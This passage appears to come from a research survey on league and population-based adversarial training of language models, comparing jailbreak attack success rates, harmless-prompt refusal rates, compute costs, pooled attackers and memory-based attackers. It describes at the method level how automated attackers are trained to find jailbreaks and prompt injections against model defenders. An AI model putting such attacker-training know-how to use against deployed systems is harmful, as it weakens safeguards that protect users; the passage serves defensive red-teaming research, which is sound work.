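One argument for a league is that a single defender may not keep an attacker's methods varied, even if the defender keeps learning. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that late in training, 83% to 88% of attacks shared a common opening when the defender was also learning, compared with 80% to 92% when it was frozen. However, each defender update was short, and more training might have made a difference.

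Pahwa and colleagues tested whether a population does better than a single pair with the same training budget. Their full method also changes how agents learn, by comparing each agent's reward with that of a peer that faced the same task and opponents. The table shows how their jailbreak guards performed.

| Guard | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 2.1% |
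| Trained as a single pair | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| Trained in a population | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Trained in a population, with peer comparison | 4.6% | 3.8% |

The population accounts for 2.3 of the 3.6 percentage points between the single pair and the full method. It helped less in code security, where reviewers judging unfamiliar programs scored 61.4% when trained as a single pair, 62.5% when trained in a population, and 64.8% when trained with the full method. Guessing would score 50%. Variety within the population also mattered, since removing the tournament's replacements and its bonus for being different lowered performance by 1.2 points.

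The league's practice of storing old opponents is also worth keeping. In Zhang and colleagues' main test, training against past versions lowered the attack success rate only from 28.1% to 25.8%, based on one training run of each kind. The stored attackers were more useful afterwards as a source of training examples. Fine-tuning the co-trained defender on examples collected under fixed attacks left a success rate of 9.0%. Fine-tuning the same defender on examples collected under the stored attackers instead left a rate of 0.25%.

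Exploitability also remains a useful goal for testing, although nobody can calculate it for a language model. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) uses two small poker games in which it can be computed exactly. In practice, testers can instead freeze the finished defender and train an attacker against it, as researchers did with KataGo. Zhang and colleagues resumed training one of their stored attackers against the final defender, and its success rate peaked at 0.59%. This is a better test than replaying old attacks, but the attacker may have won too rarely to learn much. GPT-5.4's 14.1% success rate on AgentLAB suggests that a different attacker could find more.

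### Whether a full league is worth its cost

Nine of AlphaStar's twelve agents were exploiters. Each agent trained on 32 specialised processors for 44 days, so about three-quarters of the roughly 16,900 processor-days went to agents whose purpose was to improve the other three. The number of test runs also grows quickly with population size. At 500 tasks per pairing, testing every attacker against every defender takes 8,000 runs with four of each and 200,000 with twenty of each. Raj and Deb note that each match requires calls to a language model, whereas their earlier work on war games used a fast simulator. They suggest testing only a sample of the pairings or using a cheaper model to predict the results. They also don't know whether training would remain stable with many populations updating on different schedules.

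Developers can get some of a league's variety by pooling existing attackers. *Adaptive Adversaries* compared a pool of three attackers with the best single attacker against each defender.

| Defender | Distinct successes, best single attacker | Distinct successes, all three attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 15 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 30 |
| Gemini | 24 | 53 |

The pool also had three times as many attempts, which may account for some of the gain. AUTOPI tries a broad range of known techniques without a population or any training.

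One attacker with a good memory could also replace several specialists. In another test from *Adaptive Adversaries*, an attacker that remembered its earlier attempts and the defender's responses succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while one without this memory succeeded in none. Both had up to 15 attempts. Similarly, Murgoci and colleagues' poker agent, which reviews earlier hands to identify an opponent's habits, won about twice as much from flawed opponents as it did without this history. GPT-Red likewise probes each defender before choosing an attack.

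Storing attacks takes less computing power than keeping old attackers running. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) uses one model as both attacker and defender and has it revisit attacks it previously failed to resist. However, a stored attack cannot adapt when the defender changes.

Nobody appears to have compared a full league with a varied pool of adaptive attackers at equal cost. Until someone does, the cheaper options are easier to justify. A developer can store old attackers, check which attack techniques they have covered, and train a new attacker against each finished model without running a league.

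A full league would be easier to justify if language models' defences had strong cycles, so that fixing one weakness kept reopening another. Evidence for such cycles is limited, and the pattern of attack transfer in the 2025 competition looked more like a ranking than a cycle. However, Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking of their attackers changed with the defender, so a single ranking doesn't fully describe how strong attackers are.
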